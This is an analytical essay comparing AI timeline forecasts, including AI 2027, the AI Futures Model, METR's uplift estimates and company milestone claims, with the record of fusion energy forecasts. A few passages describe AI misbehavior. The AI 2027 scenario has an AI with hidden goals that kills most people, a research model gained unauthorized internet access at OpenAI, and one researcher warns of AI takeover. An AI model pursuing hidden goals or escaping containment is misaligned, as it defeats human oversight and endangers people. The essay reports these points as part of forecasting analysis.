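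The tripling is a rough figure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5 times a year, but their range runs from about 2 to 37. They worked out how fast AI had improved, subtracted the part that extra compute explained, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Any mistakes in the first two numbers therefore affect the estimate for algorithms.

Owen's forecast was also too cautious about what compute would achieve. He expected AI to be helping mathematicians formalize their proofs by 2030. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude went well beyond that, finding a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified as correct. As far as anyone can tell, training compute had grown at about the expected rate, so extra resources don't explain the early arrival. The designers of TFTR and NIF, by contrast, had been too optimistic about what their machines would achieve.

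More training compute does not reliably produce a better model, though. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than models from smaller runs, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers now put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. The size of the largest run, which both Cotra and Epoch tried to predict, has become a poorer guide to what AI can do.

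Cotra's 2050 date looks much too late, but this evidence doesn't settle the question. Nobody has yet trained a model that is clearly transformative by her definition, so her anchors remain untested. NIF's designers knew how much energy their laser would deliver but were wrong about how much it would take to ignite the fuel. A forecaster with perfect data on compute could similarly overestimate or underestimate how much transformative AI requires.

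### Will compute keep growing?

Developers can't increase their compute this fast for much longer unless economic growth speeds up. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch assumes that they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply, unless companies more than doubled their investment each year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

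OpenAI already plans to expand its data center power a little more slowly. It tripled that power in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and expects to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027.

#### Investors

In the autumn of 2026, investors became less sure about funding AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

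A fall in share prices matters more now than it would have a few years ago, when the largest cloud companies could pay for data centers with the cash from their businesses. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed that cash in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

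Investors have kept paying, however. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares two weeks after the November 5 fall, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Without counting revenue, that would cover two years of computing at the company's current rate of spending, but less than one year if its spending keeps quadrupling. The fusion program never had funders like these, but shareholders can sell their stakes in an afternoon, which Congress could not do.

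#### Voters and power

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

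The votes have probably had little direct effect so far. Companies can build in other towns, and a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so losing a site today mostly reduces capacity from late 2028. The effect would be much larger if whole states did the same.

Power has not yet been the limit that Epoch AI feared. Its central estimate in 2024 was that American AI data centers would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. By July 2026, AI was already using tens of gigawatts worldwide. The largest single sites are at about one gigawatt, while the 2030 training run would need 6. However, Epoch found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers could also spread a training run over several sites.

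Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, and this source of growth will probably end first. Runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Once runs stop lengthening, training compute will grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers add chips faster.

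#### Chips

AI chips are in short supply, and their rental price rose by about 30% in early 2026. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

Even if chip sales grow much more slowly, there might be enough chips for the 2030 run. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, some 13 million of them that year. By the end of 2029, the total will pass 800 million if yearly sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, or reach around 210 million if the factor is only 1.6. Interpolating between Epoch's estimates gives a requirement of perhaps 30 million H100 equivalents for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about a seventh of the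 smaller total. One developer could plausibly control that many, though not several developers at once.

Chinese developers are worse placed because a US rule in force since November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026).

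### What slower growth would do to a date

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much later AI milestones would come if compute grew more slowly. It measures AI progress by the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task AI could complete at that rate doubled about every seven months.

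Their model has two parts. The length of task depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into steady growth in proportion to it. The length of task then follows the same rule:

growth in task length = c × growth in compute

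where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic, so that they count doublings per year. If compute doubles half as often, so does the length of task.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

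The evidence for the model is limited. In two families of AI models that differed mainly in size, task length rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that pattern holds more generally, the delays would be longer. The model also assumes that researchers' labor doesn't limit progress in algorithms. If AI that does research could improve algorithms without much more compute, a slowdown in compute growth would matter less. With human staff added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts progress by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

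Recent history fits the rule only loosely. Epoch's index of AI ability has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so a new method can evidently change the rule's constant.

If the rule does hold, working out a new date is simple. Suppose a milestone would arrive in year D on the old trend, and in year s growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate. Then

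new date = s + (D − s) / k

Halving the growth makes k equal to ½, which doubles the remaining wait. Training compute would then grow about 2.2 times a year (the square root of 5) instead of 5 times. If this happens at the start of 2027, the milestone of month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2031, and Cotra's 2022 median forecast moves from 2040 to 2053. Whitfill and colleagues found a longer delay for the 2029 milestone because the slowdown in OpenAI's projections, though it starts later, is much sharper than a halving.

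A forecaster might also assume every year that the old growth rate is about to return. In each year of half-speed growth, AI makes only six months of progress by the old standard, so the predicted date slips by six months. This drift of 0.5 is about the same as in fusion forecasts over the twenty years to 2023. Each AI forecast could be correct about what full-speed growth would achieve, but the date would keep moving back until that growth returned or the forecaster stopped assuming it would.

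## AI 2027 and forecasts that assume the fastest feasible progress

Since early 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has published its forecast dates and its reasons for changing them, so readers can follow its record much as they can follow the American fusion planners'. Like the planners' dates, the group's are conditional. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the authors took 16 months to agree that this was what they meant.

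The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI has made its software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027 the AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals it. OpenBrain's AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task. When staff find signs that it has goals of its own, a committee of government officials and company representatives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and, with some luck, people keep control.

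### The headline year and the authors' own dates

When work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, the year by which he gave even odds. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they made few changes because moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. His own median was 2031.

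The authors still considered 2027 about the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median falls in 2029. A reader who took the title as the median would be two years too early.

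The AI Futures Project later compiled its members' old forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
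| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

From the end of 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast date slipped about three and a half years in just over three years. That is a drift of 1.1 years per year, close to the drift of 1 in the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, his drift was about 3 and Lifland's nearly 5, but drift measured over months mostly shows how easily a forecaster can change his mind.

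Newspapers made the slip look bigger. According to AI Futures Project, several of them compared the old most likely year with a new median, or mistook the default setting on the group's website, which used Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's view. The group admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and the title *AI 2027* also drew attention to the earlier year.

### What titotal criticized

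The authors published a timelines model alongside AI 2027. One version extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete to estimate when AI could replace human coders. The forecast depended heavily on whether this length would keep doubling at a steady rate or grow "superexponentially", with each doubling faster than the last. Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at 45%.

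The choice matters because a superexponential curve of this kind reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The forecast date then depends mainly on the assumed 10%, and requiring AI to handle tasks of a year instead of a month hardly changes it, because the last doublings take almost no time.

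*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a long analysis by a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticizes this curve in particular. Titotal objected that no data supported the curve, that its shape was arbitrary, and that the forecasters had replaced a fitted trend with their own judgment when predicting one of the benchmark scores. Titotal also argued that the model was more complicated than the evidence could justify. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger recalls setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

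Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He conceded that a graph they had posted online did not represent the model's typical path to superhuman coders in 2027. He dropped one argument for superexponential growth, and agreed they should have explained that even the "exponential" version speeds up once AI helps with research. He later accepted that the number of freely chosen values was a reason to distrust the forecast.

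He disagreed that forecasters should leave out what they cannot measure. He thought some speedup was plausible on general grounds, since an AI that can do a 100-year task probably needs little more to do a 1,000-year one. He also defended overriding the fitted trend, because it leveled off at a score of 0.5 when people had already scored 1.0. By then he had revised the model, and its two versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, with a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. He thought this made 2027 a serious possibility, and that nobody had a better model.

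In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. He may be right, but titotal seems to have been right about the main point. The model's output was largely the authors' judgment in mathematical form, and readers who took it for a measured trend were misled. This is little evidence about whether the judgment was good. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

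### A new model and a clearer condition

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. It estimates how fast effective compute will grow and how much is needed to build an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. In the model, AI then takes over more of the research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The group runs the model many times, varying every input it is unsure of, and gets its probabilities from the spread of results.

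*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the new model, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, a drift of roughly −5.

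The condition became explicit only in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that this had been unclear. Their supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed no such slowdowns. The group's dates from before and after August are therefore not fully comparable, because it is unclear how far the earlier forecasts assumed the same condition.

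This is like quoting a single Program Logic from the 1976 fusion plan. The nearest is Logic V, the maximum effort. ERDA's planners printed the other four beside it, so a reader could see what a less willing government would get. The AI forecasters attach probabilities to their dates, which ERDA did not, but those probabilities all belong to one scenario. (They have also written *AI 2040*, which describes a world that agrees to slow down. It is a proposal more than a forecast.)

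The comparison is imperfect because ERDA's forecast was conditional mostly on funding, while the AI Futures Model already includes an estimate of how computing power will grow. A fall in investment would count against the model, at least in part, but a government ban on large training runs would not. The November update's phrase, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", is better because "as fast as is technically feasible" could be used to excuse almost any missed forecast.

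### The uplift calculation

The August update also added a method simple enough to do by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. At an uplift of 1, AI is no help at all, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals until programmers work as fast as they would with an Automated Coder:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

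Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a needed uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

| What changes | Months | Automated Coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (2, 5 months, 20) | 21 | May 2028 |
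| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Needed uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The needed uplift is the most speculative of the three numbers, but it matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters more, although someone could in principle measure it. The estimates between 1.04 and 4 all have some support. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4.

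The surveys at Anthropic also show how much the forecast depends on the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Taking both survey figures at face value in April would have put Automated Coder in September 2026. The forecasters discounted them because they thought employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and that the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. Correcting for Mythos lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the gain was doubling more slowly.

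Kokotajlo was struck that this method, METR's task lengths and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave him nearly the same date. Because he picked the inputs for all three, their agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may still have been biased toward their existing views.

The Automated Coder milestone is also hard to score, because it depends on whether a company would sooner give up its programmers or its AI, and no company has to make that choice. AI could pass the milestone and people could still disagree about which month it happened.

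### Grading the story and the November forecast

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to check them against actual progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story. The story reaches superintelligence 33 months after publication; at 65% of that pace, it would take 51 months, until mid-2029. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on what they counted and how they averaged it.

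The forecasters gave themselves these grades, though their methods are public and the grades were not flattering. The grades also average very different things. The speedup of research by AI, which drives everything in the second half of the story, was much further behind than the rest, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. Some events predicted for mid-2026 had not happened either, such as the Chinese government merging its companies' AI projects.

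The number that had been lagging then rose sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

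Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, did this arithmetic five days later and concluded that AI's contribution was about five months ahead of the story, which reaches 1.7 around April 2027. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers, in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

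A reader should be careful with this revision. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check the curve of test scores but hardly the 80%. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version of the AI Futures Model had also put the chance of a speedup this large by November at less than 4%. One of the new forecasts, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of that model that match METR's estimate, so it relies on the extreme end of a model that had given recent events a low probability. Simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

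Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's study of how AI speeds up AI research is no evidence about the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expect that step to be slow, perhaps because data from other fields is hard to collect, therefore have no reason to change their minds. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speedup. His first objection seems right, and is a good reason to treat the group's two milestones separately.

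The full title of the November post says it looks like the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". The forecasters left the condition out of this headline and stated it a few paragraphs later. With fusion, it was mostly other people who omitted the condition.

### From the conditional date to an unconditional one

Since the group leaves out the chance of a deliberate slowdown, readers who want to know what will actually happen have to supply it. The formula is the one that applied to the fusion budgets, and the numbers here are again invented. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance if somebody does. Suppose also that the chance of a substantial slowdown before then is 30%. The overall chance is

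0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48

so "likely" has become slightly less likely than not. With a 10% chance of a slowdown the result would be 56%, and with a 50% chance, 40%. None of these changes is dramatic, because the deadline is close and a slowdown would have little time to work. For a date in the 2030s the correction could be much larger.

The calculation has a flaw that matters more for AI than for fusion. Fast progress is itself a reason to slow down. Imagine that AI is on a fast path with a probability of 60%, and would then produce the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 unless someone intervened. On the slow path it would not arrive in time anyway. If governments or companies step in 40% of the time on the fast path, but only 10% of the time on the slow one, the four possibilities are:

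| | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 36% | 24% |
| Slow path | 36% | 4% |

The forecasters would say 60%, because they ask what would happen if nobody ever intervened. But the researcher arrives in only 50% of the futures in which nobody does intervene. Calculating the overall chance requires that 50%, and using 60% would make the result too high. The same difference affects anyone who later scores the group's forecasts. The futures without a slowdown would include a disproportionate number in which AI had been disappointing all along, so the forecasts would look worse than they were.

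### What could break the condition

OpenAI has already paused parts of its work twice. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

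The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only some of the training. Even if both had stopped all progress at OpenAI, its dates would have moved by less than a month, and its competitors kept working, so it would be hard to call this a substantial slowdown. The rules that followed may cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has to review a model before its own staff can use it. This kind of delay is difficult to measure because nobody announces when it ends.

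It is also unclear whether the September pause counts as deliberate. OpenAI chose to stop because its containment had failed. If developers can't run a powerful model safely, one could say that going faster was not technically feasible, and that the forecast should have accounted for the pause. Someone defending a missed date would probably prefer to call the pause a choice, since that would excuse the miss.

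Calls for a longer halt have grown since METR's report. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. So far there is little sign of a pause at Anthropic, the company METR examined. It was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

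Companies that want to slow down together also have a legal problem. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Governments don't have that problem, and since August the European Commission has had the power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). But a company can train a model and use it for research without selling it in Europe, so a restriction might delay customers' access by a year without delaying the milestone.

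Unlike the fusion planners, who wanted their condition to be met, the AI 2027 forecasters hope theirs won't be, and they hope their forecast will help prevent it. If they persuade enough people, there will be no Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and critics will probably count the forecast as another failed AI prediction.

### What to write down before the date

That criticism would be unfair, since a slowdown would leave the forecast untested, like the one for a fusion plant in 1998. But a forecaster who was badly wrong could use the same defence, because there will almost certainly be some pause, law or lawsuit to blame before the end of 2027. It would be best to limit the excuse now, while nobody knows who will need it.

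The first step is to define how large a slowdown must be to count. The November update uses the word "substantial" without defining it. A usable definition might count only a halt or a cap on training that affects the leading developer for at least three months in total. This threshold is arbitrary, but any stated number would be better than arguing in 2028 about whether a slowdown was large enough.

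It would help even more if forecasters stated how much delay a slowdown can excuse. If work halts completely for six months and then resumes where it stopped, the forecast date should move by about six months, or less if chips and ideas accumulate during the halt. A forecaster who gave even odds by September 2027 should then move that date to March 2028 at the latest. For a partial slowdown, the rule for slower computing growth sets the limit. By this standard, OpenAI's two pauses excuse a delay of less than a month, and only in a forecast about OpenAI.

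Forecasters can also be scored on what happens before any slowdown begins. They could publish the test scores, the speedup from AI and the coding uplift they expect in each quarter of 2027. If the government stopped AI development in August, readers could still check the forecasts for the first half of the year. The AI Futures Project is better placed than most to do this because it has graded its scenario in the same way and published its model's settings.

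Even a written definition may not settle whether the milestone has arrived. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" roughly as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. That same week, Ajeya Cotra read the policy alongside METR's report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in writing its report.

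## Dates that fusion and AI companies give while raising money

Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike the AI 2027 forecasters, have AI models to sell, and both have given dates for future milestones while raising enormous sums. Fusion startups have been doing this for longer. Sceptics reasonably suspect that such dates are sales talk, but the need for money can make a date earlier in several ways, most of which don't require lying.

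### How the need for money makes dates earlier

A venture capital fund usually has to pay its investors back after about ten years, so a founder who says fusion will take thirty has little to offer it. Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist, writes in *Twelve Axioms of Fusion Energy R&D* that developers give early dates partly because they need "a palatable timescale" to attract investors. Elections and yearly budgets have a similar effect on government programs.

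His example is General Fusion, a Canadian company. By his account, it first said its power reactor was five years away, then in 2010 said eight years, and around 2020 gave the date as 2030. (He places the first statement in 2000, which can't be right, because Michel Laberge founded the company in 2002.) After 2010 the projected date slipped by about 1.2 years per year, but the wait never exceeded about ten years, so it always fitted within the life of a fund.

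Funders also choose among proposals, and an early date makes a proposal more attractive. Suppose that fusion will arrive in 2045 and that ten teams make honest estimates. Their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five years. On average, the earliest estimate will be about 2037, 7.7 years too early. With forty teams, roughly the number of fusion companies in 2025 according to Abrams in *Fusion Time*, it will be almost eleven years too early. If the team with the earliest date gets the money and the publicity, the public will hear a date that is far too early, even though every team was honest.

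Some planners may understate time and cost on purpose. In 2002 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects, such as railways, bridges and roads. Almost nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest planners would have erred in both directions and learned from their mistakes, so many planners must have lowered the figures to win approval. The example of the ten teams weakens this argument a little. If officials keep approving the most optimistic proposals, the approved projects will keep exceeding their forecasts even when the planners are honest.

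Jassby accuses fusion planners of the same thing and says their machines always cost three to five times the original estimate. NIF cost about twice its planned price, so "always" is too strong, but the claim is roughly right for ITER.

Dates can also become firmer as people repeat them. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* described OpenAI as "tracking toward" these systems, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described it as "aiming"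 to build them. A journalist at The Information wrote of a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who appeared alongside Altman. Someone can call an outcome plausible while giving it a 30% chance, but predicting it usually means thinking it more than 50% likely.

Companies also turn their own earliest possible dates into expected ones. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic cited that essay in its recommendations to the White House and said that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

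### What a missed date costs

A company that misses its dates should lose credibility, and that risk should make it more careful, but the effect seems weak when the deadline falls after the next round of fundraising. Helion, a startup near Seattle that Altman backs, said in 2021 that its prototype, Polaris, would produce net electricity as soon as 2024. It did not, yet investors put in another $465 million in June 2026, at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* (Proctor, 2026).

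Contracts with penalties ought to have more effect. In 2023 Helion agreed to start supplying Microsoft with electricity in 2028 from Orion, a 50-megawatt plant it is now building in Malaga, Washington. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, said at the time that the company would owe financial penalties if it failed. The size of the penalties is not public, so it is hard to say how much they would hurt Helion.

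In 2026 Helion removed from its website the prediction that its Orion plant would begin producing electricity by 2028, as Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. The site now says that the plant will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining the phrase. At a conference that summer, Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, said that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She also said that the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the plant must supply any electricity by then to meet that requirement.

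The new wording on the website is close to what the contract requires. A penalty clause seems to have made Helion careful about what it could be liable for, rather than prompting it to give its best guess. That best guess may be full power by the end of 2030, the date that Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gives in November.

### What four fusion companies promised

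| Company | What it promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAE | Between 2012 and 2014: commercial power by a date between 2018 and 2024 | No plant |
| Lockheed Martin | In 2014: a prototype in five years and a usable reactor in ten | Neither came on time |
| Helion | In 2021: net electricity from Polaris as soon as 2024 | Missed, and the goal is now easier |
| Helion | In 2023: electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |
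| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | In 2018: its test tokamak, SPARC, finished in 2025 | Missed; breakeven now due in 2027 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | In 2025: its first power plant, ARC, on the grid in the early 2030s | Not yet due |

(The TAE dates are a range that Jassby gives for four companies together. TAE was then called Tri Alpha Energy.)

The companies have missed every promise in the table that has come due, but by very different amounts. Commonwealth, which came out of MIT in 2018, first expected to finish SPARC in 2025. Seven years after making that forecast, it expected to finish in 2026, a drift of 0.14, which is much better than ITER's drift of 1. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from ARC, about half of the plant's planned output.

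Helion's date for Orion has also slipped less than the headlines suggest. In 2023 the company promised 50 megawatts only after a year of building up power, which meant about the end of 2029. The date for full power has therefore moved back by about one year over three and a half years, a drift of 0.3. The bigger change is that Helion no longer clearly says it will deliver any electricity in 2028. Nine days after Neuhauser's report, the summary of TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) still missed this change and described Helion as planning to supply Microsoft by 2028.

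Helion's change to the goal for Polaris is more serious. The company used to promise "net electricity", meaning that the machine would generate more than it consumed. It now promises only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which a machine could do while consuming a hundred times the electricity it recovered. Helion says the old term "was not well defined", but as Neuhauser points out, the term is in common use and every fusion developer is working toward net electricity.

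Two physicists published papers this year that question Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner doubted Helion's assumption that the fuel's nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the nuclei cool, and far more efficiently than past estimates suggest. Outsiders have trouble judging the reply because, according to Neuhauser, Helion publishes much less of its research than competitors such as Commonwealth.

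Investors are still interested in Helion. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* that the company added $35 million to its June round a week after Neuhauser's report, although the investors may have agreed to invest before the report came out. The building work on Orion is also real. In June, Washington state's health department granted Orion licenses for radioactive materials and air emissions, according to Łysoń (2026) in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*.

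#### The industry's own survey

The companies' trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, regularly asks its members when fusion will first supply electricity to a grid. Most have said in the 2030s, and in recent surveys most have said by 2035. The respondents run the companies that need the money, so their answers don't independently support the dates in the table.

The survey is, however, compatible with most of the companies failing. If forty companies each had an independent 5% chance of supplying a grid by 2035, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A founder could honestly expect fusion by 2035 while running a company with a 95% chance of missing that date. The true chance of at least one success would be lower than 87%, because most designs need the same tritium supply and tough wall materials, so the companies' chances are not independent.

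### Jassby's rule

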